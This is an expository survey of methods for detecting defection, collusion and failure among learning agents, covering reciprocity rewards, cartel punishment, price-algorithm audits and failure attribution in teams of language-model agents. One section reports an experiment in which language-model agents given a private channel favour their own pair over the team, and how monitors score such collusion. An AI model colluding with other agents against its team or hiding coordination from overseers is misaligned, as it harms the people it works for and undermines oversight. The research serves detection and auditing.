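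A 2009 experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues separates judging by results from judging by expected consequences. One person chooses between a die that usually splits some money equally and a die that usually splits it unequally. If the person chooses the first die and it happens to give an unequal split, an agent that judges by results counts the person as a defector, while an agent that judges by expected consequences does not. The people in the experiment relied heavily on how the die had landed.

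### Keeping a balance of influence

The partner may also be learning, in which case its policy changes during the interaction. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) developed agents that punish a partner when they infer from its behaviour that it is not following a cooperative learning algorithm. In two games, these agents cooperated with one another and largely avoided being exploited.

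Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, instead train agents called Reciprocators to return good for good and harm for harm. A Reciprocator measures a partner's influence as its own expected payoff given what the partner did, minus its average over what the partner usually does, as in the training method COMA. It measures its own influence on the partner in the same way. In each round, it adds the partner's influence to a running balance and subtracts its own. It then receives an extra reward equal to

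balance before the round × its own influence in this round.

If the balance is negative, the Reciprocator earns this reward by harming the partner, and if it is positive, by helping.

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma usually cooperate half the time, and that only immediate payoffs count. In round 1 the Reciprocator cooperates and the partner defects. The Reciprocator gets 0 instead of the 1.5 it would get on average, so the partner's influence is −1.5. The partner gets 5 instead of the 3 it would get on average, so the Reciprocator's influence is +2. The balance is now −1.5 − 2 = −3.5.

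In round 2 the partner cooperates. If the Reciprocator defects, the partner gets 0 instead of an average of 1.5, and the Reciprocator's extra reward is −3.5 × −1.5 = 5.25. Cooperating would give it −5.25. After the Reciprocator defects, the balance returns to 0 because each player has exploited the other once. The subtraction keeps one offence from leading to endless punishment.

Unlike approximate Markov tit-for-tat, this method detects harm that brings the partner no gain. However, its baseline is the partner's usual behaviour, so an agent that always defects has no measured influence. Zhou and colleagues therefore update the baseline slowly, using older games as well as recent ones, so that a partner cannot quickly make defection look normal. Even so, once a partner had learned to cooperate predictably, its measured influence also shrank towards 0, the extra reward faded, and the Reciprocator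 began to exploit the partner. The partner then defected more, which restored the incentive to reciprocate, and the cycle repeated.

In a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2, two ordinary learners scored −1.98 each. When a Reciprocator was paired with an ordinary learner, the Reciprocator scored −1.03 and the learner −1.06. In Coins, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 points in earlier work for agents that had to model each other's learning. But Reciprocators see the full state and everyone's actions and rewards, which real partners rarely do. The researchers also chose by hand how much weight to give the extra reward.

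### When a public signal identifies the deviator

Economists have studied a harder case, in which players see only a noisy public signal and not each other's actions. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, the members of a cartel agree to restrict output. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, and a low price may mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they start a price war, in which they all produce more for a fixed period before returning to the agreement. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know this, but they still have to fight the price war, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

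Suppose two agents share a lake, an agent gains 2 by overfishing, and the only public signal is whether the stock has declined by the next day. A decline has probability 0.1 if both keep to the limit and 0.4 if one of them overfishes. The agents can deter overfishing with a penalty after every decline, such as closing the lake for a while, that lowers each agent's payoff by 7. Overfishing then raises an agent's expected penalty by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, slightly more than the gain. But even when nobody overfishes, each agent loses an average of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 a day. The signal makes overfishing detectable over time, but the agents can't tell from it who overfished, so the penalty has to fall on both.

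Now suppose the agents can also see on which side of the lake the stock has declined.

| Behaviour | Decline near A | Decline near B | No decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the limit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| A overfishes | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| B overfishes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The agents can agree that A pays B 11 after a decline near A, and that B pays A 11 after a decline near B. If A overfishes, its expected payments rise by (0.30 − 0.10) × 11 = 2.2, which is more than it gains by overfishing. If both keep to the limit, the payments cancel on average, so the agreement doesn't change their expected payoffs. In a repeated game, the agents could make these payments by adjusting their shares of later catches.

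Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin gave general conditions of this kind in 1994. A player's deviation is detectable if it changes the probabilities of the public signals. To tell who deviated, the players also need different players' deviations to change those probabilities in different ways. For any two players, the vectors of signal probabilities for each player's actions must be linearly independent when the vector for expected behaviour, which they share, is counted only once. With two actions each, this takes at least three possible signals, so "decline" and "no decline" are not enough. If conditions of this kind hold and the players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them.

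A single decline near A is still weak evidence. It is three times as probable if A overfished as if B did, but it also happens on one in twenty days when nobody overfishes. The payments work without establishing who overfished on a particular day, because they make overfishing unprofitable on average.

### Groups that work against their team

Checking agents one at a time can miss a group that deviates together. When Ann and Ben both used the old program for their report, neither could have improved the result by switching alone, so only a comparison that changes both choices reveals the loss.

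Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, use group comparisons to look for collusion in teams of language models. Their agents discuss a shared task, such as dividing up software jobs or moving patients and supplies between hospitals, and then make their choices. A formula F gives the value of the combined choices to the whole team, which makes the intended objective explicit. A group of at least two agents is "Δ-collusive" if

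F(intended choices) − F(the group's actual choices, with a baseline for everyone else) ≥ Δ.

This difference is a regret, the gap between the payoff obtained and the payoff a specified alternative would have brought. The best possible choices are often unknown, so in practice the researchers compare the payoff obtained with what the same agents achieve under normal operation.

The formula is useful because there are many counterfactuals about groups. Six agents can form 57 groups of two or more, and each group has many combinations of choices. Running the language models again for every combination would take a lot of compute, and the conversation would differ each time. With a formula, an auditor can change the group's choices and recalculate the value immediately. However, relying on a formula limits the method to tasks with an explicit score and no long chain of later consequences.

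A group can also favour itself without lowering the team's total. In the hospital task, some pairs that the researchers had told to pursue their own interests usually did better than their colleagues, while the team's loss stayed at its normal level. Nakamura and colleagues therefore calculate a "coalition advantage". They first find each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret outside the group minus the average regret inside it. If agents outside the group each missed out on 4 points and members each missed out on 1, the advantage is 3. Another language model, GPT-5.4, also reads the conversations and scores them for signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

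The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. In one condition the two agents were not told to collude, and in another the researchers told them to maximise their joint reward.

| Out of 19 models | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| Conversation score rose by at least 1 point | 2 | 15 |

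With the channel alone, the average conversation score rose by 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no rise. Eleven of 19 models is also close to what chance would produce. So the agents often talked in a way the judge found collusive without measurably acting on it, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". When they ran one model, GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times instead of 10, its advantage rose significantly, by 2.18. But they had picked that model because its earlier result was high, and they present the finding as exploratory.

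Some of the talk may not have been collusive either. In one private message, an agent names the job it wants and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplication, as a good colleague would. Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the judge's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs on whether collusion had occurred (rank correlation 0.67). It agreed less well on whether agents had tried to interfere with others' decisions (0.37) or manipulate them (0.42). The private channel also let the pair communicate more, and the experiment cannot fully separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

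Nakamura and colleagues knew which two agents to examine. Without this knowledge, an auditor would have to search every possible group of agents, and some groups would show an advantage by chance. Also, agents in a market are supposed to compete, so there is no joint objective to use as a baseline.

### Auditing a seller's prices

Many sellers now let algorithms set their prices. In simulations, some of these algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites evidence from German petrol stations, where prices rose substantially after both firms in a local duopoly switched to algorithms. Under the prevailing reading of American law, collusion is illegal only if there is an express agreement, which these algorithms never make.

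Hartline and colleagues propose to audit each seller separately, using data its algorithm records. A competitive seller responds as well as it can to market conditions. A colluding seller passes up easy profits, because it could undercut the others and doesn't. The audit measures these forgone profits.

The choice of alternative prices is crucial. Suppose busy and quiet days are equally common, and a seller with no costs charges $10 on busy days and $4 on quiet days. Its rival also charges $10 on busy days, so the seller would double its sales on those days by cutting its price to $7.

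| Price | Earnings on a busy day | Earnings on a quiet day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 every day | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| $7 every day | 700 | 70 | 385 |
| $10 every day | 500 | 0 | 250 |
| Actual: $10 busy, $4 quiet | 500 | 400 | 450 |

No single price would have earned more than the actual average of 450, so the seller has no "best-in-hindsight" regret. But if it had charged $7 whenever it charged $10, it would have averaged 550. Hartline and colleagues use this stricter comparison, calibrated regret, which allows a different replacement for each price the seller used:

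R = max over σ of the average of [u(σ(p)) − u(p)],

where u(p) is the profit at price p and σ is any rule that replaces each price with another. Here the regret is 100. A seller passes the audit if its calibrated regret is close to 0.

Hartline and colleagues (2024) justified the stricter measure with an example in which one seller has extra information about demand, but the measure also matters when no seller has such information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, constructed a market without busy and quiet days in which one seller steers another's algorithm towards high prices. Both earn more than in any competitive equilibrium, and neither has best-in-hindsight regret in the long run. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), two standard algorithms that minimise this weaker regret settled on competitive prices in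 simulation, but the paper also proves that minimising this regret is compatible with arbitrarily high collusive prices.

An audit of calibrated regret can also help trace high prices to one seller. Two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while charging more than competition would support. If one seller manipulates another that responds well to the market, the manipulator fails the audit and the other passes.

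The auditor must estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. If the algorithm sets prices partly at random, the auditor can use the times it tried each price, giving more weight to prices it tried rarely. The 2025 version also covers prices the seller never tried. Since sales do not rise when the price rises, the auditor assumes that sales at an untried price would have matched those at the nearest lower price the seller did use, which is the highest level that fits the data. A seller that has not tried enough prices may therefore fail the audit even if it is competitive. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think the seller should have to supply the evidence. The audit also needs a lot of data, so it suits online markets with frequent sales.

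The auditor rarely knows the seller's costs, and high costs may justify a high price. The audit therefore uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. In a simulation with a million rounds, two sellers had costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Competitive prices would have been 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers' algorithms usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor thought 0.3 was plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate costs separately.

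### Harm without intent

A seller can fail the audit without having colluded in any ordinary sense. The algorithms in that simulation settled on high prices because they misestimated how profitable each price was, not because they threatened or rewarded each other. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) acknowledges that the test catches sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes as well as those whose algorithms have learned strategies like tit-for-tat. Hartline and colleagues reply that a profit-seeking seller has no good reason to use a bad algorithm, because good ones are easy to obtain.

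The test can also miss bad intent. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller who tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the seller ends up running the competitive one, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin toss. They accept this result and argue that no test based only on observed data could assess the algorithm itself rather than its behaviour.

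Another difficulty is that the audit holds the rivals' prices fixed in each round. A seller may keep its price high because it expects a cut to start a price war. It may be right, and American courts do not treat such caution as illegal in itself. Judge Stephen Breyer asked in 1988 how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The audit in effect requires this, since a seller passes only if its prices would make sense were its rivals not to react.

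How much this matters depends on what happens after a failed audit. A regulator that only requires the seller to replace its algorithm can act on regret alone, because buyers pay too much whether the cause is a plan or a mistake. A fine for conspiracy requires evidence of intent, which payoffs do not provide. Messages can help, but they are unreliable too, because agents may discuss a plan they never carry out, as the private conversations in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment show. A stronger case would combine a message proposing the plan, choices that match it, and a loss to others that would not have occurred under the expected behaviour.

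## Finding the failing agent in teams of language models

A team of language models can fail even when every agent is cooperative. One agent might search the web while another does the calculations, and an error by either can make an answer wrong many steps later. The trace usually contains every message, but someone still has to work out which step to correct, a task researchers call failure attribution.

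*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a typical case in which a team had to count the films that appear in both of two top-ten lists. At step 12, the WebSurfer agent retrieved a table of rankings. At step 16, the Assistant agent compared the lists but overlooked *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and counted the film just below it instead. At step 19, the team answered five, but the correct answer was six.

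### The decisive step

Most researchers look for the decisive step, which is the earliest erroneous step whose correction would have turned failure into success. For a failed run with steps 1 to T, let Yₜ be 1 if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at step t, with the agents carrying on from there, and 0 if not. The decisive step is

t* = min {t : step t is an error and Yₜ = 1},

and the failing agent is the one that acted at step t*. In the film example, correcting the final answer at step 19 would also have worked, but step 16 came earlier, so the failing agent is Assistant.

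This is a but-for test that compares an agent's action with a correct one, so it fails when two agents make separate mistakes and either one alone would make the answer wrong. Correcting one mistake leaves the other in place, so no step counts as the cause of the failure.

Another difficulty is that language models often respond differently to the same input, so a correction might lead to success in three continuations out of five. Someone then has to decide how many successes are enough to identify the failing agent.

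A run can also fail because no agent took a necessary action. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They searched each failed run for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the task was still possible.

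Naagarajan and Streif label the point where such an agent gave up, but they treat this as a convention rather than a discovery. Under the definition above, giving up could be a decisive step, because the run might have succeeded if the agent had done the missing work. Whether a failure has a decisive step therefore depends on whether the term means "the step that ruined the task" or "the step where a correction would have worked".

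### Labels from readers and labels from injected errors

The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, made failure attribution a standard test. It contains 184 failed runs from both hand-built and algorithm-generated teams. People labelled each run by reading it and judging which step, if corrected, would have made it succeed, but they did not test the correction. Early methods identified the labelled step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses the same labelling practice.

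Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, instead start with a successful run, replay it exactly up to some step, introduce an error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the result only if the run now fails. They therefore know that the run would have succeeded without the error and don't have to rely on a reader's guess. The benchmark contains 12,326 such failures from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error.

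### Judging from the transcript

Finding the decisive step takes the least compute when a language model judges the transcript. The judge may read everything at once, check the steps in order until it finds an error, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining steps contains the error. In each case, it only estimates what a correction would have done. AgentLocate, a system from the 2026 paper *Who Broke the System?*, defines the decisive step by a counterfactual, but its judge reasons about the log and never runs the corrected version.

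Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, helps the judge by first mapping which earlier steps each step took information from. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and which agents relied on it. Finally, the judge considers whether a correct action was possible at each candidate step and whether it would have made the run succeed. In the film example, the map connects steps 12, 16 and 19. The table was correct at step 12 but the comparison at step 16 was wrong, so DeFA identifies step 16 as the failing step.

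The table shows how often each of four methods was right when all used the language model GLM-5.2. The figures for Who&When Pro come from 300 text runs.

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Who&When Pro: agent | Who&When Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
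| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Reading the whole Who&When transcript at once rarely identified the exact step of the failure, but it came within three steps of it in 68.5% of runs. That may be close enough for a person who will read that part of the transcript anyway.

On Who&When Pro, some methods seem better at naming the decisive step than the agent, even though the step normally reveals the agent. This is because the agent scores cover only 89 runs by teams, while the step scores also cover runs by single agents, which seem to be easier. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its tests because methods already do almost perfectly on them. DeFA's step score of 80.3% therefore probably overstates how well it finds the decisive step in a team.

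A judge also needs to see what each agent saw. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that full traces improved accuracy by up to 76.5% over traces that left out some of the agents' inputs. If the log had omitted the table WebSurfer retrieved, a judge could not have told whether WebSurfer or Assistant made the mistake.

### High scores without a diagnosis

Some of the improvement since 2025 may reflect how researchers make the labels. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. A simple classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found the injected error in 95–100% of runs.

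In one of these systems, which plays text games, the agents' recorded reasoning stops after the injected error. The rule "choose the last step with any reasoning" was right in 310 of 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 was right in 58.8%. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned where the text stopped instead of how to find a mistake. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the smallest model's score fell by 98 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by only about 4.

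Injected errors can also change which method looks best. On the AFTraj benchmark, a classifier that reads one turn at a time and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of errors. The classifier did better on injected errors (65.7% against 48.1%) but much worse on errors the agents had made themselves (20.0% against 54.5%), which are the kind someone debugging a real team needs to find.

Naagarajan and Streif found a different shortcut: always naming the last step. This was right in 67–96% of cases in their data because so many labels marked the point where an agent gave up. The same rule barely beat chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay. They recommend reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule that uses only a step's position.

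### Measuring where a run was lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested judges against measurements instead of labels. They restored a failed run to the situation after various steps and let the agent continue many times from each. The proportion of successes estimates V(hₜ), the chance of success after the history hₜ up to step t. Each step's responsibility share is the drop it caused, divided by the chance of success at the start:

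ρₜ = [V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)] / V(h₀).

Suppose a team's chance of success starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.6 after the search, to 0.1 after the comparison and to 0 after the answer. The steps' shares of the total drop are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. The shares always add up to 1 for a failed run, and adding the shares of one agent's steps would give that agent's share. Shen and colleagues did not need to do this because they studied single coding agents.

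Four judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave 188 answers about 47 failed runs. The judges named the step where the chance of success fell most in only 7 of those answers. The researchers tested 95 of the steps that judges had named and found no fall in the chance of success at 64 of them. Two of the judges reported a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs.

The judges may have been less wrong than this suggests. The measurement compares an action with what the agent usually does at that point, whereas the decisive step is defined by comparison with a correct action. As with COMA's baseline, this makes habitual errors look small. If Assistant misreads such tables nine times out of ten, misreading one lowers the chance of success by only about 0.1 relative to its usual behaviour, even though reading it correctly might have made success almost certain.

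The judges' answers were still a poor guide for deciding when to abandon a run. Starting the task afresh at the point chosen from the measurements raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while starting afresh at the step identified by a judge lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. However, the measurements required a lot of computation, with an average of 331 continuations for each failed run.

### Testing a correction by replay

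Instead of measuring every step, an investigator can change one step and run the agents on from there. Several systems do this in different ways:

- DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes the run.
- CausalFlow replaces a step and runs the later steps again where it can. Where it cannot, it predicts what would have happened.
- Causal Agent Replay keeps the actions before a step fixed, changes the step and runs forward repeatedly to estimate the chance of each outcome. It can use the Shapley value to divide credit among steps that interact, but its developer has tested it only on two artificial causal models.

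*AgenTracer* uses replay and injected errors to produce training examples for a small model, which then judges transcripts by itself. This moves most of the computation for replay to the training stage. On Who&When, the trained model outperformed much larger models by up to 18.18%.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test that shows how replay works in detail. An agent handles refunds, product recalls and damaged stock for an imaginary online shop. After it fails, another model reads the whole run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The test then has five stages:

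1. A program starts from the beginning and repeats the agent's actions up to the chosen step, checking that every response from the shop's system is identical to the recorded one.
2. It carries out the replacement action.
3. The original agent continues by itself, and another program checks the final refunds, stock and emails. The researchers repeat this five times.
4. As a control, they return to the same step, repeat the agent's original action and let the agent continue five more times.
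5. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate in the control.

The control matters because an agent may do better on a second attempt without any help. When the researchers picked steps at random and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the control, a useless diagnosis would have received credit for those successes.

In one 44-step run, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the agent failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models proposed corrections.

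| Proposed correction | Models | Success with correction | Success in control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 7 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| Rewrite the email at step 43, less successfully | 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | +60 |
| Look up a certain order at step 34 | 2 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| Change the amount of a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

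Corrections at steps 34 and 43 both helped. By definition, step 34 is the decisive step if three successes out of five are enough and if failing to look up the order was an error. Canale and Soulis avoid choosing between the steps by scoring whether a correction works, and they acknowledge that an effective correction need not target the earliest cause.

The best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points over 62 failures (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest score was +32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired. The models' repair scores correlated only moderately (0.43) with how often they chose the step that most other models chose, so a benchmark based on agreement would have ranked them differently.

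Each diagnosis required ten continuations of the agent, and the recorded runs averaged 66 steps. The diagnosing models used between about 1,100 and 41,700 tokens of reasoning per failure. The researchers kept only failures that the agent repeated reliably, and they needed 792 attempts to find enough of them. Their results therefore concern the systematic mistakes of fairly small models and may not apply to rare slips.

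A model that can repair a failed run may not be able to prevent the failure. In a second test, models watched the same runs as they unfolded, without being told whether each would fail, and could replace one action before the agent did something irreversible, such as issuing a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from +45.2 to +30.6, while three other models did about as well as before. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read something, but the agent could still make its original mistake afterwards.

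Canale and Soulis's test has only one acting agent. Replaying a team would also require restoring what every other agent had seen and letting each one react to the change. If a correction then worked, it might be because another agent responded well to it. Agent-specific effects measure the part of an effect that passes through other agents' responses.

### When a copy differs from the original run

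Replay is useful only if the restored run behaves as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so any difference between the original and restored runs had to come from the environment or the restoration.

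They saved the environment at 24 points, restored five copies of each snapshot and let the script continue. At every point, the five copies behaved identically to one another, but they diverged from the live run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The environment uses a sequence of pseudo-random numbers to decide which tool calls fail. The live run had already used part of this sequence, but the snapshots did not record its position, so each copy started again from the beginning. The copies therefore drew the same numbers as each other, but not the numbers that the live run drew next. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, every copy matched the live run at all 24 points.

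In structural causal model terms, the snapshot had left out some of the noise. Comparing copies with one another could not have revealed this, because they all had the same fault. Rebuilding each state by replaying the recorded actions from the start worked, because it drew the same random numbers as the live run. Canale and Soulis rebuild their states this way, and their simulated shop has no chance events.

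The mismatches never changed the final result in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded. A language model might instead give up or change its plan, but the researchers did not test this. The experiment shows that restored runs can diverge unnoticed, but not how often this leads to a wrong diagnosis.

### A standard for replay evidence

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to a feature of its history should test the claim by restoring the same state, changing only that feature, and letting the same agent continue. The investigator should also let the agent continue from the restored state with nothing changed, and report how well this run matches the live one.

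How closely a restored run must match the live one depends on the claim. To say what would have happened in that particular run, the investigator needs an exact match when both use the same random numbers. To estimate how a change affects the chance of success, the investigator only needs repeated continuations to agree with the live agent's behaviour within a margin chosen in advance. An investigator may also use a method that needs less computation, such as a transcript judge, after validating it on cases already tested by replay.

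No measured match of this kind was reported for any of the methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, including DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and Who&When Pro. But the standard also has difficulties, and its proposers have not yet applied it to a real attribution.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same seed, none of four pairs of responses matched, whereas all 34 pairs matched on a server they controlled. Investigators may therefore have to run an externally hosted model many times, which supports claims about probabilities but not about one particular run.

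Strict checks also exclude some failures. Shen and colleagues discarded any run whose replay did not reproduce the recorded responses, and could reconstruct only 70 of 94. The other 24 contained programs that print something different each time they run. If such programs are also harder to debug, results from the remaining runs are too favourable.

Changing only an agent's history can also create a situation that could never have occurred. Suppose an agent overpays a customer and later fails to balance the accounts. If an investigator deletes the payment from the agent's history but leaves the money in the customer's account, the agent will face accounts that don't match its history. This tests the effect of remembering the payment. To test the effect of the payment itself, the investigator has to go back to before the agent made it.

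### Decisive steps and assigned roles

An agent may do its job even though its step is the one that needed changing. In the film example, Assistant had to compare two lists and misread one, so the decisive step was also a deviation from its role. But suppose the team's instructions required WebSurfer to use the first official table it found, and that table contained a misprint. WebSurfer would have followed its instructions, yet choosing another table would have made the answer correct. WebSurfer is then the failing agent if "error" means a wrong result, but the run has no decisive step if "error" means a departure from the agent's role.

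Many of Canale and Soulis's repairs made the agent read a document, page or order that it had skipped. These worked nearly as well as redoing the faulty action (+41.1 points compared with +46.5). In some tasks, the skipped document was a memo whose title gave no hint that it changed the promised delivery dates. Reading it would have helped, but nobody had told the agent to read every memo, so skipping it was not clearly a violation.

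The rule of blaming the earliest step can also excuse an agent that failed in its role. Suppose the film team had a checker that was supposed to compare the count with the table but approved the answer without looking. A proper check would have prevented the failure, but Assistant's mistake came first, so only Assistant counts as the failing agent. Under this rule, agents whose job is to catch other agents' mistakes will rarely be blamed for missing them.

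| What happened | Did the agent depart from its role? | Would a correction have saved the run? | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant misreads the table | yes | yes | Assistant |
| WebSurfer follows its instructions and finds a misprinted table | no | yes | the instructions |
| The checker approves without looking | yes | yes, but Assistant's error came first | the checker as well |
| WebSurfer reports in the wrong format, and nobody misunderstands | yes | no | nothing urgent |

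Replay can fill in the third column, but the second requires a comparison with the agents' instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between where a fault originates and which component should be repaired. It notes that the fault sometimes lies outside the agents, and recommends first ruling out faults in the environment and in the program that marks the answers. If that program had the wrong number of films recorded, correcting any of the agents would only have made the team worse.
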